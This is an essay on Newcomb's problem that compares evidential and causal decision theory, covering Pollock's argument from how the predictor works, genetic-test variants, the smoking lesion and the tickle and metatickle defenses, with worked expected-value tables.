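# Newcomb's problem for agents who reason about how the predictor works

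## Newcomb's problem and the agents who face it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring. The agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and it keeps whatever is inside. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a good record forecasts the choice. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing it does now can change what the opaque box contains.

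| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published the first discussion of it in 1969. To prevent evasion, he added the rule that the predictor puts no money in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the choice to a random event. He said little about how the predictor works. In a reply to readers' letters that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, Nozick suggested that the predictor might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures human brains to test a theory of psychology.

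### Two ways to calculate

Both camps can reason by expected value, multiplying what each possible outcome is worth by its probability and adding up the products. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given the news that it performs that act. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that it is right, and suppose that R is the same for those who take one box and those who take two. Suppose too that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Then the two acts have these evidential values, V:

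V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing pays $900,000 on average and two-boxing pays $101,000. One-boxing has the higher average payoff whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, where R is the probability that the predictor is right. This simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005.

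So a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make one-boxing the better act under EDT. The exact cutoff depends on the ratio of the prizes. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, notes that it rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the general result: any predictor that beats blind guessing will make one-boxing better under EDT if the large prize is big enough relative to the small one, even if the predictor is not equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people, and one-boxing does have the higher expected payoff at that accuracy, $600,000 against $401,000.

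Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The forecast lies in the past, so the agent uses a single probability p that the opaque box is full, whichever act it is considering. The causal values, U, are:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = U(one box) + 1,000

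Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, and R does not enter the calculation. The payoff table shows this without probabilities, since the lower figure in each column is $1,000 larger than the upper one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates*, meaning that it does better in either case.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, though, and many of the readers who wrote to the magazine thought it did here. They accepted it only when the states in the columns are equally probable given either act, whereas a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The dominance also disappears if we relabel the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", because two-boxing then pays less than one-boxing in the first column and more in the second.

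Nozick formulated the readers' rule himself in his original essay, then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two candidates is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because he reasons that choosing academia would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but does not influence it, and Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies should depend on influence. He also conceded that a parallel case cannot settle a hard one on its own, and that whoever offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case seems harder.

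### Two retorts

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box mostly leave with a million, and people who take two mostly leave with a thousand. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they came to choose. He said the predictor had reserved the million for people it expected to choose irrationally.

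Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends this reply with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people also tend to take one box. One-boxers then get rich, but only because they have better opportunities, and each of them still forgoes the $1,000 in the other box. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses a brain scan, with a neural trait in place of eye color. Restating the taunt as a claim about expected returns does not help, because the expected return on an act, in the sense the argument requires, is its value under EDT.

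Lewis did not think his reply should convert anyone. He imagined a predictor that leaves a million exactly when it forecasts the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, but no such predictor is possible. If one-boxing were irrational, one-boxers would get the million, which would make one-boxing rational. The same goes for two-boxing. If the two acts were tied, nobody would get the million and two-boxing would pay $1,000 more, so they would not be tied. This leaves what Lewis called a standoff, in which one-boxers can keep believing that foreseeable riches always go to the rational and two-boxers can keep denying it.

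Wells tries to turn the taunt against EDT with the following case. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether it is on. The agent may look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

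If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, buying proves that the box holds the check and guarantees a gain of $3,000, while taking the box free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, buying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box free loses $4,000 for certain. An evidentialist who looks will therefore buy in either case. Foreseeing this, she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. The causalist looks, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. Everyone had the same chance at the check, so unequal opportunity cannot explain the gap. The evidentialist's loss does, however, depend on her being unable to commit in advance to taking the box free whatever the light showed. If she could, she could look at no cost and do as well as the causalist.

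Two-boxers have their own reply, which builds on a case Nozick described in Gardner's column. The opaque box is transparent on the far side, and someone has been staring into it for a week. Suppose that person is the agent's friend. If she sees the million, she hopes the agent will take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. If she sees nothing, she still hopes the agent will take both, so that the agent at least gets $1,000. The one-boxer therefore acts against the advice they know a better-informed friend would give.

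An evidentialist can answer that the agent has to act on what it knows, and it does not know what the friend sees. If the friend called out the contents, whatever they were, the evidentialist would take both boxes too. But this answer commits the evidentialist to paying to avoid information in some cases. Wells considers a version in which the agent may look into the box before choosing, or pay to choose without looking. At 90% accuracy, an evidentialist who looks will take both boxes, with an expected $101,000, while one who does not look will take one box and expect $900,000. An evidentialist would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells grants that this does not refute EDT by the standard of riches, because evidentialists who pay a small fee still finish wealthier on average than causalists.

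Philosophers remain divided: in PhilPapers' 2020 survey of philosophers who publish in English (*Survey Results*), 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question favored two-boxing, 31.2% favored one-boxing, and 30.8% gave some other response. Another 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists leaned further toward two-boxing in the previous PhilPapers survey, where 19 of 31 took both boxes and 8 took one, according to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* The magazine's readers preferred one-boxing, with 89 of the first 148 letters favoring one box and 37 favoring two. Letter writers are hardly a random sample, but a margin of more than two to one suggests that not everybody finds the dominance argument obvious.

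### Whose probability is R?

Only one of the correspondents who took both boxes, the economist William Bamberger, made a real attempt to find the other side's mistake. He complained that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when the question is what a given individual would get. This complaint bears on the EDT calculation above, which used a value of R that an outside observer could compile from past cases. But the agent making the choice is a particular individual that knows a great deal about itself, and EDT requires it to use its own credences (degrees of belief), given everything it knows.

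Neal therefore makes it part of the problem that the agent's private knowledge leaves the predictor's accuracy where it was. Write B for everything the agent knows:

Pr(predictor is right | agent takes one box, and B) = Pr(predictor is right | agent takes both, and B) = R

Under the accuracy condition, the agent expects the predictor to be right with probability R whichever act it performs, even given everything it knows about itself. This knowledge, Neal's B, may include living in Paris, having hated a course on decision theory, or feeling a first inclination toward one box while still deliberating. The agent may use the public accuracy figure in the EDT formula if the condition holds, but otherwise that figure can be badly misleading.

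In one of Neal's examples, which sets aside Nozick's rule about random choices, everyone chooses by a private lottery. Half the population takes one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee the outcome of any lottery, so it predicts one box for the first group and two for the second. It is right 80% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Given this accuracy, EDT favors one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for two-boxing.

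An agent who knows that it belongs to the first group can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is in the opaque box. The prediction is then certain to be right if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. The evidential values are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

An agent's knowledge of its own lottery *screens off* its act from the prediction, meaning that the act gives the agent no further evidence about what the predictor forecast. In Bluecomb, knowledge of one's own eye color does the same, so an evidentialist who knows her eye color takes both boxes, as a causalist would.

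CDT doesn't need this condition because its formula doesn't include R, but EDT's case for one-boxing depends heavily on it. The condition is more plausible for some predictors than for others. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, an agent with an odd history may suspect that it is among the other 10%. Neal points out that this suspicion is much harder to maintain if the predictor is right about 99.99% of people.

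### Agents that cannot think of everything

Decision theory usually describes an ideal agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The standard rules of probability require this, since they assign probability 1 to every logical truth. An ideal agent given the rules of arithmetic already knows whether any large number is prime.

A resource-bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, and must often act before it finishes reasoning. Every person and every computer is resource-bounded. Neal allows the chooser ample time with pencil and paper after the predictor has filled the boxes, but he accepts that real people will rely on an informal method and hope it comes close to the correct inference.

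Such an agent, unlike an ideal one, faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not yet computed or proved. Neal mentions that an agent could decide to take one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. The agent knows its number, but until it adds the digits, a credence of about one half that the total is even seems reasonable. An ideal agent would already be certain whether it is even.

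Newcomb's own variant of his problem can serve as a harder case. The predictor writes an integer on a slip of paper and puts it in the opaque box, and the agent gets the million only if the integer is prime. Not knowing which integer is on the slip is ordinary uncertainty, which the agent could resolve by reading the slip. But if the integer had several hundred digits, an agent with only pencil and paper could read them all, have no more facts to gather, and still not know whether it would get the million.

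Such limits also matter for an agent's view of itself. Lewis observed that someone who is still deliberating cannot yet be sure what he will do, so he must lack some knowledge of his credences, his values, or the standard of rationality he will follow. An agent that knew all three and could draw every consequence at once would already know its choice and have nothing left to deliberate about. An agent facing Newcomb's problem therefore seems to start with some ignorance of where its own reasoning will lead. How much it doesn't know, and about what, depends on the agent and the predictor.

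Some of the readers who wrote to the magazine in 1973 saw that the predictor's procedure might matter, and said their choice would depend on when it made the forecast. If the forecast came after they had begun to consider the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect the decision; if it came before, they would take both. A predictor might use population records, a brain scan, or a detailed simulation of the agent. Neal thinks that even CDT favors one box in the simulation case. Two of these methods could have the same accuracy R but differ in what the agent can learn about the forecast of its choice. The philosopher John Pollock argued that reasoning about how the predictor works supports a form of causal decision theory. Whether he was right depends on what changes for an agent with limited time and self-knowledge once it asks how the predictor made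 its forecast, which the payoff table does not show.

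## Pollock's argument from how the predictor works

John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, spent years building OSCAR, a computer program meant to reason and plan in a world it knows little about. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010), he argued that one-boxers and two-boxers both had incomplete arguments. Each side points to something that seems relevant but needs a general principle of rational choice to get from there to a decision, and Pollock thought the principles they had used were incorrect. He proposed to fill the gap by considering how the predictor makes its prediction, and concluded that this supports a form of CDT.

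### What the standard arguments leave out

One-boxers start from the fact that people who take one box usually leave with a million, and two-boxers from the fact that nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box contains. Each side can accept the other's fact, so settling the choice requires a further rule.

EDT's rule would complete the one-box argument, but Pollock had already rejected that rule in *Causal probability* (2002) because of cases like this one. Suppose a single gene causes both a desire to smoke and a propensity to cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers. Under the rule, this is a reason not to smoke, even though giving up smoking would not prevent any cancer.

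Two-boxers would presumably complete their argument with dominance, but this rule is also wrong unless they restrict it. A student who dislikes studying could reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, but she would be ignoring the effect of studying on whether she passes. Two-boxers can exclude such cases, as Nozick did, by applying dominance only when the act has no influence on the state. But one-boxers deny that influence is what matters, and restating the rule does not explain why a strong correlation between the choice and the contents of the box should count for nothing. If we knew what produced the correlation, we could at least consider whether it gives the agent a reason to take one box.

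### Probabilities for an agent with limits

Pollock's version of CDT is part of a larger theory of how limited agents should decide. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he asked what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations", rather than what an ideal agent would do. He argued that subjective probabilities, the degrees of belief from which EDT and most versions of CDT begin, make no sense for realistic agents. One reason to agree with him is that a complete set of credences would be too large. Forty yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion possible combinations of answers, and the agent would need a probability for each. In *The Need for an Epistemology*, he made a similar point about a robot exploring another planet, which has to plan from "thin" knowledge of probabilities because it cannot have a complete set.

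Pollock used objective probabilities instead. His "nomic" probabilities reflect statistical laws, so an agent can investigate them and be wrong about them. A limited agent will know only a few. It might know how often the predictor is right about people who take one box, and how often it is right about philosophers, but not how often it is right about philosophers who take one box. The rules of probability allow that last figure to be anything from 0 to 1. Pollock therefore developed principles for estimating such figures, which he summarizes in *Publications* (2013), an annotated list of his work. The estimates are *defeasible*, meaning that the agent may rely on them until it learns something that undermines them. An agent facing Newcomb's problem could therefore assume that the predictor's public record applies to it, until it learned something about the predictor's method that made its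 own case different.

Pollock then used nomic probabilities to define causal probability. Take an act A, an outcome O, and two possible backgrounds, Full and Empty, for the state of the opaque box. The ordinary probability of the outcome given the act is a weighted average over the backgrounds:

PROB(O given A) = PROB(Full given A) × PROB(O given A and Full) + PROB(Empty given A) × PROB(O given A and Empty)

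Pollock's causal probability, C-PROB, is also a weighted average over backgrounds, but it takes account of the direction of time. In a case this simple, the difference is that the act no longer affects the weights:

C-PROB(O given A) = PROB(Full) × PROB(O given A and Full) + PROB(Empty) × PROB(O given A and Empty)

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and half of all opaque boxes are full. The ordinary formula gives a full box a weight of 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. The causal formula gives it a weight of 0.5 for both, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspicious acts, which are good news, and efficacious acts, which are likely to bring about good results.

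The philosopher Brian Skyrms had given a related definition using subjective probabilities. Pollock used objective ones instead and avoided treating causal dependence as an undefined basic notion. A reviewer of *Causal probability* found that the system "hangs together nicely", but expected many readers to balk at its requiring a prior grasp of which properties support generalizations from past cases and of what defeats an inference. An agent needs the same grasp of both to apply a predictor's statistics to itself.

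Pollock also held that agents should evaluate whole plans, because they often have to choose actions in groups. He thought they should adopt a good plan and improve on it when they find better ones, rather than search for the best plan, which may not exist and which a real agent could not find if it did. He extended causal probability to conditional plans, such as taking a medical test and then acting on the result. His treatment of Newcomb's problem involves choosing such a plan.

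### The gene and the test

Pollock treated Newcomb's problem as a "quasi-real-world problem", in which the agent may assume that events fit the broad outlines of how we think the world works. The predictor is therefore not a magician. It must rely on some objective property of the people it predicts that correlates strongly with how they choose, such as a set of personality traits, a gene or an early childhood experience. Neal, who quotes these passages, also retells the story Pollock built on them, in which the property turns out to be a gene with two variants. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

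1. People with the "one-box" variant of the gene tend to take one box, and people with the "two-box" variant tend to take both.
2. The predictor reads the gene before the agent chooses, and puts the million in the opaque box only if it finds the one-box variant.
3. An agent that knew its variant should take both boxes, whichever variant it had.
4. If an agent should make the same choice whatever it might learn about its gene, it should make that choice without learning anything.

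It follows that an agent that does not know its variant should take both boxes.

Pollock supported the claim about informed agents by imagining a genetic test, which is free in one version and costs $500 in another. An agent that tests positive for the one-box variant knows that the opaque box contains the million and can take the $1,000 as well. An agent that tests positive for the two-box variant knows that the opaque box is empty and that the $1,000 is all it can get. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that each agent should take both boxes. Since the result would not change the choice, he concluded that an untested agent should also take both boxes and should not spend $500 on the test.

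Most defenders of EDT would accept the advice to the tested agent, because once the agent knows whether they have the gene, their choice gives no further evidence about the prediction. Neal suspects that agreement is not quite complete. For example, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would take one box even if both boxes were transparent.

Pollock also used the gene to answer the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" He assumed that it affects only people's inclinations when they "have not completely solved the problem" and makes nobody irrational. If half of all people have each variant, then half of those who have solved the problem find the million in the box. By taking both boxes, they receive on average

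0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

If the same people took one box, they would receive on average

0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

The predictor can have a good record even if it is wrong about half the people who think carefully, as long as there are few of them. Suppose 1,000 people play, and 900 follow the inclination their gene gives them while 100 reason the problem through and take both boxes.

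| | One-box variant, box full | Two-box variant, box empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people who follow their inclination | 450 take one box and get $1,000,000 | 450 take both and get $1,000 | $500,500 |
| 100 people who reason it through | 50 take both and get $1,001,000 | 50 take both and get $1,000 | $501,000 |

The predictor is right about all 450 one-boxers and about 500 of the 550 two-boxers (91%). One-boxers leave with $1 million each and two-boxers with about $92,000 on average, but the careful reasoners do slightly better than everyone else. One-boxers are rich because of their gene, just as blue-eyed people get rich in Wells's Bluecomb, so the gap supports the taunt less well than it appears to.

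### From a known gene to an unknown one

Pollock infers what the agent should do without a test result from what it should do with one. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky rely on a similar step, the sure-thing principle, which Neal quotes with approval. According to this principle, if we prefer one option to another in every possible state of the world, we should also prefer it when we don't know the state. The example of the student who would rather not study shows that the principle needs a qualification. She prefers not having studied whether she passes or fails, but she should still study if that makes her more likely to pass.

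A causalist applies the principle only when the act doesn't influence the state. The agent's choice doesn't influence its gene, so Pollock's step is valid for a causalist. An evidentialist applies the principle only when the act is no evidence about the state. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the evidential value for an untested agent is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more with either variant of the gene, but its evidential value is lower because the probability of each variant depends on which act the agent is considering.

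Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A treatment may help in both mild and severe cases of a disease, yet treated patients may die more often than untreated ones because doctors give the treatment mostly to severe cases. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient should compare mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe, because treating the patient will not make the disease more severe. The gene, like the severity of the disease, was there before the decision, so the analogy seems to favor Pollock. An evidentialist can reply that the doctor has examined the patient and knows how severe the case is, so she learns nothing more about it from her decision to treat. The untested agent does not know its gene and can still learn something about it from its choice.

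Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, gave the general form of this reply in a 2014 book, in a passage Neal quotes. According to Ahmed, the agent faces a different problem after the test because it no longer takes its choice to be a symptom of what is in the box. It can therefore be rational to prefer one box before the test and two boxes after it, whatever the result. Pollock could object that the agent learns nothing new from the test about what its choice would cause, and that a change in what the choice merely indicates should make no practical difference. Ahmed answers that assuming this from the start would "beg the question against EDT".

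I think Ahmed is right that Pollock's step cannot refute EDT. The step is valid only if the evidence an act provides about things it does not influence is irrelevant to choice, which EDT denies.

But the evidentialist can work out in advance that, whatever the test shows, she will want both boxes once she has seen the result. When people foresee that any new information would lead them to the same conclusion, they usually adopt it at once. Ahmed's reply requires him to treat this habit as unreliable whenever an act is a symptom of something the agent does not know. He supports his position with two examples, which Neal finds rather unlike Newcomb's problem.

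### What the test is worth

The disagreement also affects what an agent would pay for the test. Suppose the test is perfectly reliable, the predictor filled the boxes before the test was offered, and a tested agent always takes both boxes. Neal adds that the offer must be rare, because if everyone took the test and then both boxes, the gene would no longer correlate with people's choices and the predictor would be right only half the time.

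The test is worth nothing to a causalist, and she would not pay to avoid it either. She takes both boxes with or without it, and her probability p that the opaque box is full stays the same. If she buys the test for c dollars, she ends up c dollars worse off.

For an evidentialist, the value of the test depends on what her taking it would indicate about her gene. Let t be the probability that she has the one-box variant, given that she takes the test. Her two best options are then worth

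V(test, then both boxes) = t × 1,000,000 + 1,000 − c

V(no test, one box) = 900,000

| What taking the test indicates | t | Value of a free test, then both boxes | Most an evidentialist would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as taking both boxes untested | 0.1 | $101,000 | $799,000 to avoid the test |
| Nothing about the gene | 0.5 | $501,000 | $399,000 to avoid the test |
| The same as taking one box untested | 0.9 | $901,000 | $1,000 to take the test |

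Wells's evidentialist would pay the same $799,000 not to look into the opaque box. She assumes that the predictor has foreseen whatever she will do after looking, so taking both boxes remains bad news. Pollock's predictor reads only a gene, and if people with either variant are offered a test by chance, accepting it may not indicate which variant someone has. The evidentialist would then refuse even a free test, so she would agree with Pollock that nobody should pay $500 for one, but for a different reason.

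An evidentialist might buy the test if the gene works by inclining people toward a decision theory, so that most people with the one-box variant are evidentialists and most people with the other variant are causalists. No causalist would pay for the test, so being willing to pay for it is a sign of the one-box variant. An evidentialist could then spend $500 on the test, take both boxes, and expect $500 more than if she had taken one box untested. Pollock would tell her to take both boxes now and save the $500. She would answer that taking both boxes untested is a sign of the two-box variant, and that buying the test lets her take both without that bad news.

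Neal makes a similar claim about smoking. In his version of the case, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. A lesion, or patch of damaged tissue, causes cancer and makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Neal thinks EDT would recommend paying a small sum to find out whether one has the lesion, and then smoking whatever the answer. He thinks this would be clearly irrational.

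Whether EDT would recommend this depends again on what buying the test indicates. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, that the lesion always leads to cancer, and that cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose also that 90% of untested smokers and 10% of untested abstainers have the lesion. Abstaining then has an evidential value of −$100,000, and smoking untested −$899,000. If the people who buy the test are exactly those who would otherwise abstain, 10% of them have the lesion. Buying the test and then smoking is then worth −$99,000 minus the price, so an evidentialist would pay up to $1,000 for the test.

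This fits Neal's story, in which causalists have no reason to buy the test, so his claim holds there. But with these figures, it fails if more than one buyer in 800 would have smoked untested and bought the test for some other reason, perhaps curiosity about the result. If buying the test indicated nothing and half of all people had the lesion, the evidentialist would pay up to $399,000 to avoid learning the result.

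### Does the agent still face Newcomb's problem?

Neal also takes both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics, but he objects to Pollock's argument for doing so. If rational people who take both boxes expect $501,000 on average, they do not believe that they will probably leave with only $1,000, so they are not facing Newcomb's problem. The 100 careful reasoners in the example above illustrate this. The predictor is right about 91% of all two-boxers, but only about half of the careful ones. An agent that knows it belongs to this group should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.5 if it takes both boxes, so the accuracy condition fails.

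EDT would then recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. If the gene has no effect on careful reasoners, the agent's choice is no evidence about its gene. One-boxing has an evidential value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. An evidentialist therefore already takes both boxes in the case where Pollock's average is correct, so that case gives her no reason to change her theory.

A limited agent also has difficulty knowing that it has completely solved the problem. People who have studied Newcomb's problem for decades still disagree about it, and many on each side are confident. The gene might influence which argument a person finds decisive after long thought, as well as which choice seems attractive at first. Suppose that 45 of the 50 careful reasoners with the one-box variant take one box, and 45 of the 50 with the two-box variant take both. Careful two-boxers then receive $101,000 on average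 and careful one-boxers $900,000. The accuracy condition can hold for these people, but a careful two-boxer can no longer expect to receive Pollock's $501,000.

Pollock also considered a predictor that uses a more complex property to forecast even rational deliberation. In that case, he wrote, the agent's choices are "entirely determined by whichever property you have", and the property may force the agent to take one box. The agent is then not choosing voluntarily, though it may think it is. Pollock maintained that an agent who really had a choice should take both boxes.

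This is consistent with his wider theory, which allows that an agent may be unable to perform an action or even to try, and adjusts the action's expected utility accordingly. But it doesn't cover the case just described, in which one careful reasoner in ten goes against the gene, because the property influences these people's reasoning without determining its outcome. Neal objects more generally that if having such a property makes a choice involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses the property. Pollock's answer would then apply to ordinary decisions as well, and Neal considers the old debate about determinism and free will irrelevant here.

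Pollock can still recommend two boxes to the careful reasoners whose gene affects their conclusions. Half of the boxes are full, the choice does not change that, and the causal value of two-boxing is still $501,000, against $500,000 for one-boxing. But these values now serve only to compare the two acts before the agent has learned anything from its decision. Once it has decided to take both boxes, it should expect about $101,000. To answer the taunt, Pollock would have to rely on Lewis's reply that the million was never available to these two-boxers.

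Neal suspects that Pollock's argument fails to persuade one-boxers partly because it involves a single gene. A real predictor would probably use many influences that nobody could list, and readers are right to be wary of a story in which one test reveals everything. But if the gene works through the agent's desires, or through the arguments it finds convincing, the agent may be able to notice these before it chooses, and so learn something about its gene without a laboratory test. The philosopher Ellery Eells based a defense of EDT on this possibility.

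## What the agent learns about the prediction by examining itself

Evidentialists developed this defense partly in response to the smoking lesion, which is like Pollock's smoking example but with a lesion in place of the gene. In Ahmed's version, which Neal quotes, Susan would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer. Neal knows of nobody who denies that Susan should smoke, but EDT seems to recommend abstaining because smoking would be a sign of the lesion.

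The "tickle defense" is that Susan can learn the bad news before she acts. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice the craving, and smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose half of 1,000 people have the lesion. The craving affects 90% of those with the lesion and 10% of those without it. The smoking rate is 80% among people with the craving and 20% among people without it.

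| | Smokers who have the lesion | Abstainers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
| People with the craving | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| People without the craving | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

If Susan knew only the figures for the whole population, EDT would recommend abstaining. Once she notices her craving, her probability of having the lesion is 90% whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

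Neal finds this "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people tell Susan to smoke because they are thinking about causes, and that evidentialists thought of the tickle afterward. Ahmed says that someone who can feel a tickle is not in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could help us choose between EDT and CDT. Neither point shows that EDT gives Susan bad advice. But an evidentialist who wants to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has to find something the agent can notice in itself, as Susan notices her craving, that makes its choice no further evidence about the prediction.

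*Egan and Agents* proposes a way to avoid this search. In its example, the onset of a migraine makes people eat chocolate, but chocolate does not cause migraines. The agent supposes that a migraine is coming, then that it is not, and sees that giving up chocolate would not help in either case. It then calculates as EDT requires, but pretends that a migraine is equally likely whether or not it eats the chocolate. The same procedure leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. However, the agent must know which facts its act does not influence before it can decide which probabilities to equalize, so the revised theory relies on causal judgments much as CDT does.

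### Eells's general defense

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells agreed with causalists that the right choice is to take both boxes, but he saw no need to give up EDT. He thought that every rational agent has something like Susan's craving, namely its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a "metatickle". Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, summarizes the defense in three premises:

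1. A rational agent's choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and the agent knows this.
2. The agent is sufficiently aware of all three.
3. If the agent sometimes fails to carry out its choice, these slips do not favor the act that fits the state of the world.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, the argument starts from the assumption that the predictor detects some feature of the agent that also influences the choice, such as Pollock's gene. By the first premise, the feature can influence a rational agent only through its beliefs and desires. Write T for a full description of these. An agent that knows T already has all the evidence that its act could give it about the feature, so

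Pr(box is full | agent takes one box, and T) = Pr(box is full | agent takes both, and T)

Two-boxing then has an evidential value $1,000 higher than one-boxing. The agent doesn't need to know which feature the predictor detects, as long as it knows that the feature works through T.

In a 1981 paper, Eells distinguished an agent's beliefs about a randomly chosen participant from its beliefs about itself, and argued that a rational agent's own act is no evidence about the prediction. Neal objects that this follows only if all participants are perfectly rational. Such people would all make the same choice, so predicting them would be trivial and there would be no record of people who chose differently. Newcomb's problem includes such a record, so at least some participants must make mistakes.

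### How well must the agent know itself?

Lewis conceded that the defense works for fully rational agents, if being rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought decision theory should also advise an agent who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts". Resource-bounded agents are often in this position.

Suppose that the predictor detects whether a person leans toward taking one box or two, that half of all people lean each way, and that people follow their leaning 90% of the time. An agent examines itself and finds that it leans toward one box.

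| How often the agent reads its leaning correctly | Probability of a full box if it takes one | Probability of a full box if it takes both | Evidential value of one box | Evidential value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has not looked | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% of the time | 99.9% | 91.7% | $998,879 | $917,667 |
| Always | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that is right about its leaning 99% of the time removes most of the correlation between its act and the prediction, but EDT still favors taking one box by about $81,000. The small prize is a thousandth of the large one, so one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the probability of a full box is over 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In this example, EDT would recommend taking both boxes only if the agent misread its leaning less than about once in 9,000 times.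 If the large prize were only ten times the small one, 99% accuracy would be enough for EDT to recommend both boxes.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies to Lewis that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that whether a given agent can apply them is a separate question. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that people can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs, so they can know what they think without being able to describe it. Comparing the best versions is reasonable if we are evaluating the theories as ideals. But a bounded agent has to choose with whatever self-knowledge it has, so Lewis's objection still applies to it.

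### A contestant who knows what the predictor asked

An agent that knows the predictor's method may need much less insight into itself. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) presents Newcomb's problem as a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra, whose predictions are right 99% of the time, has interviewed the contestants. The first contestant, a single parent, takes one box and wins $1 million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the parent's choice. She says that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, then takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

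Viger and his coauthors favor one-boxing, and the story seems to make fun of the philosophers. Neal points out that the student could have worked out the forecast. She knows from her classmates' reaction that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and she knows that Cassandra had no other information. She can therefore be confident, before she chooses, that the opaque box is empty. Taking it alone would get her nothing, so an evidentialist in her position would also take both boxes. The accuracy condition fails because she should expect the forecast to be wrong if she takes one box.

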